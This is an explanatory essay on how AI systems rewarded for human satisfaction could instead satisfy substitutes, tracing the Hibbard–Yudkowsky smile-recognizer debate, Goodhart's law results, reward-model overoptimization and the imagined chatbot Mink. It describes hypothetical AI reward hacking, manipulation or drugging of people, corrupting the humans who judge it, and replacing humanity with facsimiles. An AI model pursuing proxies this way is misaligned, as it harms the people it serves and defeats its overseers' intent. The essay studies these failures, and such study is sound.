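# When an AI satisfies substitutes for people instead of people

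## How an AI's goal identifies people, and how substitutes can meet it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend and value. One family of proposals makes human satisfaction itself the goal. Designers build the system to bring about whatever people want, approve of, or are happy with, rather than a list of outcomes the designers chose. The system then needs a way to identify which things in the world are people and what those people want. A capable system may be able to meet the goal more easily by satisfying something other than the people its designers had in mind, such as a lifelike model of a person or a new creature that is content with almost anything.

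An *optimizer* is a system that searches for the action that scores highest on its objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe the usual set-up. The designer's preferences among outcomes are too complex to write down, so the agent works from a proxy, a scoring rule that only approximates them. Programmers may write the proxy by hand or create it by fitting a neural network to people's choices. The agent learns how its surroundings respond to each plan of action and carries out the plan with the highest expected score. The score depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reaches it.

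A *preference criterion* is an objective that scores outcomes by how much they satisfy people's preferences, win people's approval or make people happy. "Maximize the number of satisfied people" is one. A chatbot whose training rewards high user ratings has another, even if nobody wrote the word "people" into the objective.

### The person test

Baum (2020), a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, divides the design of any AI guided by society's views into decisions about standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). In a preference criterion, the *person test* is the rule or learned classifier that determines standing, while measurement determines what counts as a given person's preference. Most problems with substitutes come from either the person test or measurement.

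A system that scores satisfaction has an implicit test for who counts as a person, even if its designer never wrote one, because the score has to measure the satisfaction of something. If the score comes from a button, anything that presses the button passes, and if it comes from customer accounts, anything with an account passes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, annotators judge sample outputs, and a scoring function fitted to their judgements then guides the model's training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that these judgements come from a small subset of evaluators and cover only a sparse set of comparisons. The fitted function therefore already contains a rule about who counts (roughly, the people the company hired), and its behaviour in cases far from those comparisons is unknown.

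In ordinary life, nobody needs a better test for people than the word "person". Arbital's *Goal-concept identification*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, similarly says that people are happy with their sense of what a strawberry is "so long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool it". An optimizer searches for high scores, so if some odd borderline case scores as well as a person and is easier to produce, it will tend to find that case even if it isn't trying to fool anyone.

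In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that cares a little about "free people getting what they want". It might count all life forms nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals, or it might digitize everyone's brain to save matter. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They also think that an AI could in principle have a goal that points at humanity indirectly, without listing every human desire, if it correctly understood who belongs to humanity (Baum's standing) and what those people want (Baum's measurement).

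### People, and the evidence of people

An AI's goal can refer to particular people or to the evidence the system uses to detect them, such as faces, words, ratings and account labels. Designers intend it to refer to the people, but the evidence is what they have available when they train the system.

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) explains why a learner may settle on the wrong goal. In his example, an AI is being trained to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects there, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The button press is the last link in a causal chain that runs from the strawberry through the observer's eyes and beliefs to a finger. If the observer once slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf, the rule "there is a strawberry" gets that case wrong, while "whatever gets the button pressed" gets every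 case right. So if the learner can model the observer, accuracy on the training data alone favours the rule about the button. Likewise, if labellers mark video clips as showing satisfied people, and a few of those clips show actors or shop-window dummies, "whatever labellers take for a satisfied person" fits the labels better than "satisfied person" does.

The AI also cannot find out by experiment which rule its designers meant. If it makes a plastic strawberry that fools the observer, the button press confirms that plastic strawberries count. Yudkowsky does not think the problem is hopeless. He suggests, for example, limiting the complexity of the learned concept so that it cannot contain a model of the observer. But a better-fitting rule may return in some other form once the system is more capable.

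Asking people directly has a related problem, because their preferences are about how the world is but their answers depend on what they see of it. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of an AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds to rank. In one world, a genocide is happening outside the picture. The person ranks the worlds about equally, though they would much prefer the one without the genocide.

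None of this need show during training. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a small, untested model in which the intended goal, E₁, is an apricot on a plate, and R is the reward signal. During training, the designers confine the agent to a narrow range of actions in which every other relevant variable stays at zero and R exactly equals E₁. An agent that pursues apricots and one that pursues reward then behave identically, and no amount of data from this phase can distinguish them. When the range of actions widens, some of the other variables change, and the agent can get a high R more easily without an apricot on the plate than with one. For a preference criterion, E₁ would be "this user is satisfied" and R would be the rating. The variables held at zero would include whether the AI can open accounts or change the user's mind by means other than good service.

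Arbital's *Context disaster* describes the general pattern. When an AI has only a narrow set of plans to choose from, the plan that does best on its objective is better, by the designers' true values, than never having run the AI, but when the set widens, the plan that does best on the same objective is worse than never having run it. The page's stock example is a machine rewarded for human smiles, which at first can earn them only by doing its job well.

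### Four kinds of decoy

A *decoy* is anything that passes the person test, or supplies the approval being counted, without being what the designers meant.

The crudest substitutes only look human. If the test for a person relies on appearance, a mannequin or a rendered face on a screen can pass it. These substitutes lack standing. A mannequin also has no preferences to measure, so the reading "satisfied" is wrong too, but that error disappears once the test excludes mannequins.

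A program that talks like a person can pass tests that rely on words. It can leave ratings, fill in surveys and say that it is delighted. This is also a failure of standing, and it is harder to repair because much of the evidence about what other people want comes from their words. Some programs may turn out to have interests of their own, but a company that set out to please its customers did not mean to please a program posing as a customer.

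An AI could also make a new being designed to be easily pleased. This being may be a person by any reasonable standard, and its contentment may be real, so inspecting it would not expose a fake. It is still not someone the designers meant the AI to serve, because the criterion covers "people" in general, while they had in mind the people already here or those who would have come along anyway. The AI has therefore been able to choose whom it serves. Humans could exploit the same opening. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) studies how someone might manipulate the values that an AI aggregates. A summary by GCRI, Baum's institute, mentions that manipulators could change the make-up of society itself, "such as through fertility policy or genocide".

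The last case is a real person whose judgement the AI has steered by flattery, false evidence, drugs or something more invasive. Even a flawless person test can't prevent this, because it correctly identifies them as a person. Their approval is real, but it is no longer a reliable measure of what they wanted, or would have wanted if left alone. The boundary between steering and acceptable influence is blurry, because telling someone the truth also changes their preferences, and nobody wants to forbid that.

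A goal that actually referred to particular existing people would rule out the mannequin, the program and the made-to-order being, but not the steered person. All four could satisfy a goal that refers only to evidence.

### An example with 1,000 units

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources and aims to maximize the number of satisfied people. Satisfying an existing person's wants as they are takes 100 units, altering an existing person so that they are content takes 10, and making a new contented being takes 1. Assume that there are plenty of existing people to satisfy or alter, and that the person test accepts all of them and the new beings as people.

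| Use of the resources | Cost of each | Count | Existing people who get what they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy existing people | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Alter existing people | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Make contented beings | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |

While the AI can only do what the top row describes, it looks like a philanthropist. Give it the means to alter people and the count rises tenfold; give it the means to make beings and the count rises tenfold again. A maximizer of the count picks the last row. (Other counting rules for populations, such as averages, give different answers and have troubles of their own.)

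An obvious fix is to give existing, unaltered people more weight. The weight has to exceed 100 before the top row scores highest, and if the AI later learns to make beings for a tenth of a unit each, it has to exceed 1,000. The designers would have to choose the weight without knowing how few units the AI will eventually need to make a being. A stricter test may not be enough either. Suppose altering people is ruled out and the test is a classifier that gives a contented being only a 2 per cent chance of being a person. A thousand such beings still yield an expected count of 20, double what the existing people yield.

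The AI also has a reason not to keep the existing people, since they use resources and are made of matter it could use for substitutes. *But why would the AI kill us?* says they survive only if the AI enjoys having humans around more than whatever "puppets" it could build from the same parts.

### Goodhart's law, and when it bites

The failure in the example is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

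That is too strong as a universal claim. People use proxies all the time, often with good results. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is not optimistic, cautions that optimizing a proxy more strongly does not always make things worse. Whether it does depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the world is a list of features, each with a minimum value, and resources are limited. All the features affect true value, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise, one could raise the proxy further by moving resources from an omitted feature to one the proxy includes.

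That alone does not show harm. Suppose true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, resources limit the world to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy tracks only x. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25. This is a clear loss if the world began at (3, 3), with value 6, but a small gain if it began at (2, 2), with value 4.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition called *Compactness*, which holds when, for any level of value, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Neth argues that this condition is too weak, since it guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and also too strong, since it rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth offers two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best achievable state has some omitted feature above its floor, and it implies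 that maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds when some omitted feature is above its floor today and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. It implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

The 1,000-unit case fits this loosely. The proxy is the number of contented beings, and the omitted feature is how well existing people's lives go by their own unaltered standards. Actual Balance then requires that those lives are not at rock bottom now, and that no quantity of contented beings would make up for putting them there. Most people would presumably grant both. Someone who thinks enough contented beings would make up for it should reject the condition, and for that person the bottom row of the table is not obviously a failure.

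Neth notes that the result concerns the long run and does not establish how quickly things go wrong, and that outside events may interfere before the proxy reaches its maximum. One remedy Neth considers is to stop optimizing once true value starts to fall, but someone has to notice the fall. Decoys make this harder because a steered person will report that everything is fine.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a different kind of condition, concerning the gap between proxy and goal. When very large errors are rare, selecting for high proxy scores still selects for the goal to some extent. As large errors become more common relative to large real successes, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. A decoy that is easy to make is an error of this kind, because it is absent from ordinary cases but enormous where it occurs.

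Marklund and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a proxy that stays safe when a very capable agent optimizes it must carry an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. It has to identify safe outcomes and also enough fallbacks for when most of those prove unreachable. The danger in their model comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random does no great damage. They also prove that a proxy carrying very little information can improve on the status quo if the agent optimizes weakly enough, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is plainly untrue of human preferences. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the required information stays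 very large even then. It is hard to say how much of this applies to a concept like "person", which generalizes rather well.

### Knowing the difference

The AI in the 1,000-unit example can pick the bottom row without mistaking substitutes for people. A really intelligent AI would no doubt notice that a mannequin is not a person, and it may know exactly which beings its designers meant, but its objective gives that knowledge no weight.

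Researchers disagree about whether real systems will turn out like this. Yudkowsky and Soares, in another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may have come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner, and it would paint the barn the same way in each case. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it. But Carlsmith adds that present systems learn from a vast amount of human writing and grasp human concepts before their motivations have settled, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what the systems pursue. Evolution could not shape human motivations through the concept of genetic fitness in this way, because humans had no such concept until recently.

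Carlsmith places more hope in AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action, since such an AI can have somewhat odd motives and still be safe. Carlsmith accepts that when an AI pursues long-term goals about outcomes with extreme optimization, slightly wrong values lead to a roughly worthless world. A strong optimizer that aims to satisfy a preference criterion has a goal of this kind, so the argument is more a reason to avoid building such an optimizer than a reason to trust it.

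## A machine rewarded by human smiles

The argument about mannequins goes back to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted machines far more intelligent than people to love all humans. He distrusted fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might search them for loopholes. He preferred to put the safeguard in the machine's reward. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward, so whatever supplies the reward shapes its behavior.

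Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the resulting recognizer into more complex machines, which would be rewarded when people are happy and penalized when they are unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat those predictions as rewards. The recognizer therefore serves as both the test for whether something is a person and the measure of that person's satisfaction. If it detects a happy face, the machine gets its reward, and no separate step checks whether the face belongs to a real person.

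In the column, Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He suggested a mother's love as the model, since a mother values each child and gives most attention where it is most needed. The column does not cover a machine that improves its score by adding things that aren't people.

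### The mannequin objection

Yudkowsky raised that possibility in May 2003 on SL4, an email list about advanced AI. He had challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one enforceable rule that would make things safer. On 29 May, Hibbard (2003) offered a draft rule in the email thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (SIAI was Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence). The rule would require any learning machine above a certain computing power, tentatively 10¹⁵ operations per second, to start with human happiness as its only reward. Experts on human behaviour would train an algorithm on faces, voices and body language to measure that happiness.

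Yudkowsky replied the same day that a euphoria drug would satisfy this rule, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people or calculated that it would lose a fight against them.

Hibbard replied the next day that this described a stimulus-response device and had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, builds a model of the world, uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions, and works out which actions led to later rewards. Such a mind would learn that human happiness goes with a loving family, food and shelter, freedom, meaningful work and friends, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. Babies, he said, start with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, which they attach to a rich understanding of their mothers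 as they learn. Hibbard added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that his understanding of the world gave him no reason to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

The example is a good one, because most people are like the husband in it. He knows what makes his wife happy, and he has also come to care about her and not just about the sound. A predictive model of the world supplies only the knowledge. Planning further ahead makes a machine more patient, but it doesn't make the machine care about anyone. If the machine's goal is still the output of its hard-wired recognizer, a better model will let it predict that friendship produces happy faces and that a mannequin factory produces more of them.

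Hibbard's argument depends on the machine coming to value the person instead of the signal, which he says will happen in any truly intelligent AI. It may happen in some, since a trained system can end up valuing something other than its reward. Yudkowsky's later example of a chatbot that comes to want delighted users works the same way. But the system could end up valuing many things other than the person, and human babies are weak evidence about machines because evolution had already prepared their brains for attachment.

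Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any grounded definition of values, that is, any definition tied to something a machine can detect. He thought leaving value words undefined was worse, because an AI's designers could then interpret them however they liked. He was right that the objection is general, since it is a problem for every design that rewards a machine for detectable signs of human welfare, but it does not include a better design.

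### Molecular smiley faces

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted the 2001 proposal. He asked whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if such a recognizer defined its goal. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using the primitive neural networks the chapter went on to discuss. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recognizer more accurate than current humans, so Yudkowsky should not assume an implementation that failed at "discriminations that are trivial to current humans".

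Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, argued that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because the AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Even simple neural networks could learn that difference, and face recognition systems were already identifying particular people in surveillance video.

This is a strong reply if the AI in the scenario is confused. It also suggests a practical remedy, which is to put pictures of smiley faces in the training data and label them as wrong. That would deal with smiley faces, but the designers would have to think of every other easy substitute before the AI found it.

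Yudkowsky answered that the AI cannot review its code and reject it for doing the wrong thing, because the AI "*is* the code". While the AI is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, it makes so many that they far outweigh its designers' frowns.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in an August 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*. The essay starts from Hibbard's phrase about trivial discriminations and separates two tasks that the phrase conflates. A program can tell two pictures apart just by comparing their pixels, but to decide whether a picture counts as a smile, it needs a rule that the picture doesn't contain. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, with no extra pixel to label it a smile.

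Examples narrow down the possible rules but still leave a great many. If images have three black-or-white pixels, there are 2³ = 8 possible images. A rule assigns yes or no to each image, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If a teacher labels five of the images, 2³ = 8 rules still fit every label, one for each possible combination of answers for the other three images. With 65,536 pixels, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of rules is 2 raised to that power. Only a learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others, lets it choose among the rules that fit.

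The essay illustrates this with two small datasets. The first is the AI's training data, in which people have labelled three smiles as positive and eight other things as negative. The second is data the AI encounters after becoming a superintelligence. The table shows how two rules classify both datasets. The rule names are only labels for the essay's two classifications.

| Items | Rule A: smiles on human faces | Rule B: anything smile-shaped |
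|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | | |
| 3 smiles | Yes | Yes |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat, a car | No | No |
| **Later data** | | |
| 1 smile | Yes | Yes |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | **No** | **Yes** |
| 2 frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | No | No |

Both rules are right about all eleven training items, so the designers could not use that data to find out which one the AI had learned. Yudkowsky says the rule the AI adopts depends on how it learns, but the correct rule depends on what the designers want. He used an earlier version of the example in a 2006 email to Hibbard. He granted that a superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile, but denied that every sufficiently intelligent mind would automatically sort them as its designers hoped. He thought extra computing power would not help.

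If the AI only sorted pictures, rule B would make just two mistakes in eleven. But an optimizer rewarded for each positive item could fill the later dataset with molecular smiley faces.

Yudkowsky then argues that the boundary the designers want depends on their values. Someone sorting artworks would say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, but someone building a machine to make people happy would not want a painted smile to count. New technology also produces cases that earlier examples cannot settle. The essay mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. Pictures of people in ancient Greece, labeled "alive" or "dead", could not teach an AI whether to switch off that life support, because nobody there was on life support and the considerations that matter in the Schiavo case had no influence on the labels.

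Yudkowsky thinks people miss this for two reasons. They sort familiar cases without effort, so they underestimate how complicated their concepts are. They also find some plans so plainly bad by their own standards that they can't imagine an intelligent mind choosing them.

The essay finally supposes that Hibbard succeeds completely, so that the AI's concept of a smile matches his judgement of every human facial expression. The AI could still take real human faces, fix them in a permanent smile and copy them. This part of the argument does not depend on a classification error, because a smile is only evidence of happiness.

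The argument from the number of possible rules is weaker than it looks, because it applies to every category anyone has ever learned from examples. The dozen cats a toddler has seen also fit a vast number of strange alternatives to "cat", yet toddlers learn what cats are. The number of possible rules shows that what a learner concludes depends mostly on its inductive bias, but it doesn't show that the bias will be bad. So the disagreement is about whether a learning system's bias matches ours in cases nobody has labelled, especially the ones an optimizer would look for.

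### The tank story

*Magical Categories* introduces its argument with a story. US Army researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

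Yudkowsky says he never found an original source and that the story may not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which disagree about whose tanks they were and whether the network had picked up the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way someone developed the film. The story likely began with a question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, asked about some early neural network research at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin suggested that the network might be responding to brightness. According to the investigation, those researchers had built their dataset in a way that avoided the problem.

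Real networks do sometimes learn accidental features of their training data, so the argument does not depend on the story. The comparison is also misleading in one respect, because the tank detector failed on ordinary photographs and its users found out as soon as they tried it. A smile recognizer could correctly classify every photograph ever taken and still mistake objects that nobody has yet made for smiles.

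### Agreement as the definition of happiness

Hibbard's third complaint in 2006 was that Yudkowsky had criticized an outdated design. Hibbard's 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* had replaced the fixed recognizer with one that keeps learning. One set of processes learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and earns reward when the people it currently recognizes agree with it. Another set learns how to act, and earns reward for human happiness as the first set defines it. Hibbard thought this safer because intelligent machines would change the world, and perhaps humanity itself.

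The paper also gives heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that machines do not cause later misery for the sake of immediate pleasure. It weights unhappiness more than happiness, and it suggests counting dead people as maximally unhappy, so that a machine gains nothing by letting unhappy people die. In 2006 Hibbard added that a machine should combine people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to increase the number of people.

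These measures address the abuses they target, but an AI could still raise its score with mannequins. Suppose ten people have an average happiness of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the recognizer accepts 990 mannequins that each register a 10. The average becomes (10 × 5 + 990 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 9.95, though nobody is happier. Averaging removes the reward for adding people who are as happy as the present ones, but it still rewards adding anything that appears happier than those people.

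Hibbard made the best case for the 2004 design in an email of June 2006. He argued that people understand each other by relying on shared ways of classifying things. If an intelligent system is rewarded for matching human classifications, it will learn to match them wherever people broadly agree, and people agree almost unanimously that a tiny molecular smiley face is not a human. Some cases would remain ambiguous, but people also agree that a mannequin is not a human.

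Hibbard had used the same reasoning a week earlier, when another member of the list, Robin Lee Powell, objected that an AI could permanently switch on everyone's pleasure centres. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognize the result as long-term life satisfaction, so the AI would not recognize it either. Powell answered that he cared about what people said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's AI aimed only to make them happy. Hibbard thought this contrast was false, because what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions.

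The 2004 design answers the argument from the two datasets, because the designers are no longer the only ones who know the right classification. The AI can ask people. Yudkowsky objects that the AI must then recognize who is agreeing. In the June 2006 email he imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" *Magical Categories* goes further, arguing that even if the amendment worked, the AI would make large numbers of things that its own concepts group with programmers, and those things would say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

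How serious this is depends on how the recognizer changes over time, which Hibbard's paper does not cover in that much detail. Suppose the system begins with eight billion real people and counts nobody else's agreement until those people have accepted the newcomer. This is a real defence, because they would reject a molecular speaker. But the system could not consult eight billion people about every object it met, so it would have to decide most cases by itself, including whether a given sound came from a person. If it wrongly accepted one kind of speaker, it could make nine billion of them and outvote humanity. It could also persuade the real people to agree, without adding anyone to the electorate. A proposal to identify people by their past, instead of by how they look or what they say, aims to solve the first of these problems.

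Hibbard later came to take related problems seriously. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concerns agents that delude themselves by interfering with their own observations. It proposes defining an agent's goal over its learned model of the world instead of over its observations. An AI that wanted to see smiles could hold a photograph in front of its camera, but this wouldn't help an AI that wanted smiles to exist, because its model would include the photograph and the camera. The approach wouldn't rule out using mannequins, since they would exist in the world and the model would represent them correctly.

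*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) goes further and discusses "corrupting the reward generator". In Hibbard's later designs, human judgements generate the reward, so an AI could raise its score by changing the people who judge. His solution is to evaluate outcomes at one time from the standpoint of humans at another. Present-day judges would presumably reject a future full of mannequins, or of people altered to enjoy anything, but the AI would still have to identify those judges correctly and work out what they would say. Hibbard wants it to learn human values statistically, because he thinks no set of rules can describe them adequately. His later proposal therefore also depends on how learned recognizers behave.

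### What modern recognizers can do

*Magical Categories* looks dated in places. It ridicules the idea of training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and then having it generate winning ones. The Go program AlphaGo later came close to doing this in a harder game. Its developers trained a network to predict strong players' moves and then improved it through games against itself. Without searching ahead, the network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program.

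Image generators also produce convincing faces, with eyes, pores and stray hairs in the right places, although nobody gave them a list of what a face contains. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument conclude that learned concepts need not leave out something vital, though he seemed to expect they would, and that a concept such as "happy person" may be learnable too.

The order of events also favours Hibbard. His plan needed a good recognizer to exist before anyone built a dangerously powerful machine, and many people in 2008 doubted that this was possible. Recognizers that match or exceed people on many ordinary images arrived while people could still correct and retrain the systems that used them. Yudkowsky calls the real problem "one of communication", because designers must get a category across to the AI during its "childhood", and that now looks easier than it did in 2008.

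His defenders reply that he never doubted a superintelligence would understand what people meant, only that it would care. His 2006 email supports them on the first point, but the remark about communication supports his critics. The two positions are compatible if the AI gets its goal early, from a recognizer with a flawed concept, and understands the flaw only later. In that case, the quality of the early recognizer matters much more than what the AI eventually understands.

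A more serious reply is that producing a typical face differs from finding the image that a recognizer scores highest. A generative adversarial network trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to distinguish them from real photographs. As long as both keep learning, the generator produces realistic faces. Suppose someone then freezes the discriminator and searches all possible images for the one it rates most face-like. That image will probably look inhuman, because the discriminator was never trained on anything like it. People who want realistic faces avoid this kind of search, but an AI whose goal is a high score from a fixed recognizer has a reason to carry it out.

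Ordinary image classifiers have a similar weakness. An attacker with access to a classifier can often make it confidently give a wrong answer by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. High accuracy on natural photographs does not prevent this, because the attacker deliberately alters photographs to cause errors.

The closest modern counterpart to Hibbard's recognizer is the *reward model*, the fitted scoring function in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It usually works well on answers similar to the examples it learned from. But if a language model is trained against a fixed reward model for too long, its scores can keep rising while people find its answers no better, or worse. Developers commonly penalize the language model for moving too far from its starting point, stop training early, or collect new human judgements of its latest answers. These measures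 help, and they are needed largely because the reward model doesn't reliably score every answer that training can find.

Some powerful systems don't search for the highest score. A diffusion model, another kind of image generator, starts with random noise and removes it in steps until something like its training images appears. More computation generally gives a more realistic face, not a more extreme one. Some researchers hope to build planning systems that work the same way, generating realistic courses of action and favouring those that an evaluator rates highly. They expect such a planner to fail by proposing realistic plans with bad results, many of which people could catch by testing plans in simulation and retraining the evaluator.

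The protection weakens as the evaluator gets more influence. When designers increase its weight in a diffusion planner, the plans score higher but become less realistic. A low weight keeps the plans close to the training data, but also limits how far the system can improve on that data. Retraining works only if the people who label the new plans can recognize a decoy. They would easily recognize a warehouse of smiling mannequins, but the substitute that scores highest under a modern recognizer might be much harder to label, because nobody has seen anything like it before.

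## A chatbot that comes to want delighted users

Hibbard wanted engineers to choose a recognizer of happy faces and wire it into a machine as its goal. Companies that build chatbots instead reward a neural network for good conversations, and whatever it ends up wanting comes out of that process without anyone specifying it. "Wanting" an outcome here means reliably choosing actions that lead to it, as a chess program reliably picks moves that lead to a win.

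*You Don't Get What You Train For*, the fourth chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot called Mink. Its makers train it to delight users and keep them as paying customers. Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine what Mink would do if it became far more capable than people and could get whatever it wanted.

Suppose training works about as cleanly as it could, and Mink wants its users to be delighted. Ordinary people are hard to keep delighted, because they get bored and have bad days that no conversation can fix. People altered to feel delight easily, with drugs for instance, would supply much more of it. Now suppose training goes slightly less cleanly, and Mink instead wants something that merely accompanied users' delight in training, such as a conversation partner who expresses delight. Mink could then design artificial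 partners that express delight more often and with fewer resources than any human does, and it would have no use for people.

### How training could produce such a want

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI in training to a squirrel. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so evolution gave them an urge to hide nuts. Hiding nuts as part of a plan to survive and breed would have required a brain that understood winter, and their ancestors had to survive winter without one. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to improve its score, also tends to find whatever mechanism is easiest to build and helps soonest. A chatbot could therefore acquire an urge to please people before it understands much about what is good for them.

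Their footnote about beavers fits Mink even better. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but in experiments they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. The urge responds to the sound, so playing it through a loudspeaker would be enough to keep a beaver busy. Presumably the urge works this way because the sound and the leak come together in a beaver's ordinary life.

During training, Mink talks with real customers, who mostly sound delighted when they are delighted, so at least three different wants would produce much the same conversations.

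| What Mink wants | Best source once it can make or alter almost anything |
|---|---|
| Users' lives to go better by their own standards | Real people, with help |
| Human users to feel delighted | People altered to feel delighted easily |
| Its conversation partner to express delight | Artificial partners built to express it |

As in the strawberry and button examples, the training data favours the bottom row whenever customers' expressions of delight don't match their real interests, as with flattery.

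A more intelligent Mink would know which partners its makers had in mind, but knowing this need not change what it wants. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports an online poll about an imaginary offer. For one dollar, a million children born next year would each carry one of your chromosomes. That would spread more of your genes than having thousands of children, yet about 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents declined. When the price rose to $10,000, only 30 per cent accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the polls too seriously, and some people may have refused because the offer came from a "shady superbeing". But plenty of people know that evolution selected their ancestors for spreading their genes, and very few have made that their goal.

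### A person test that no one chose

Hibbard's critics could find the flaw by reading his proposal, because the recognizer was the machine's goal. Mink's makers, by contrast, may have written a good objective. Suppose the company measures delight without error and counts only verified human customers. That determines which conversations training rewards, but not what the network comes to want. Mink never met an artificial partner in training, so nothing penalized it for wanting something that artificial partners could also provide.

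The person test in this case is part of a learned preference. The makers can't repair it by adding "count only humans" to the objective, because the objective already includes that. They could add conversations with artificial partners and reward Mink for placing no value on those partners' delight. This would help with the kinds of partner they thought of, but it has the same weakness as labelling pictures of molecular smiley faces. They would also struggle to check whether the fix had worked, since nobody can yet reliably read a large network's preferences from its weights.

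The gap between an AI's training objective and its preferences could also work in people's favour. A company that rewarded a chatbot only for selling subscriptions might end up with one that was fond of its customers, as some salespeople are. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is very unlikely, because a chatbot with any of many other preferences would have sold subscriptions equally well.

### Facsimiles and edited people

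An AI with no use for people might still leave them alone if it cared about them slightly. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares humans to horses and cows. The number of horses fell dramatically once people had cars, and those that remain exist because some people like them. Cows survive partly because nobody can yet take a cow apart and make something more useful from the pieces.

In the discussion below the post, Soares grants that an AI may well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He expects this to lead to a *facsimile*, a human-like being built to suit the AI better than a human does, and he does not count that as human survival. He compares this to people preserving the natural environment, who might end the suffering of wild animals and change much else to their own taste. In his view, a humanity preserved in the same way would no longer be humanity.

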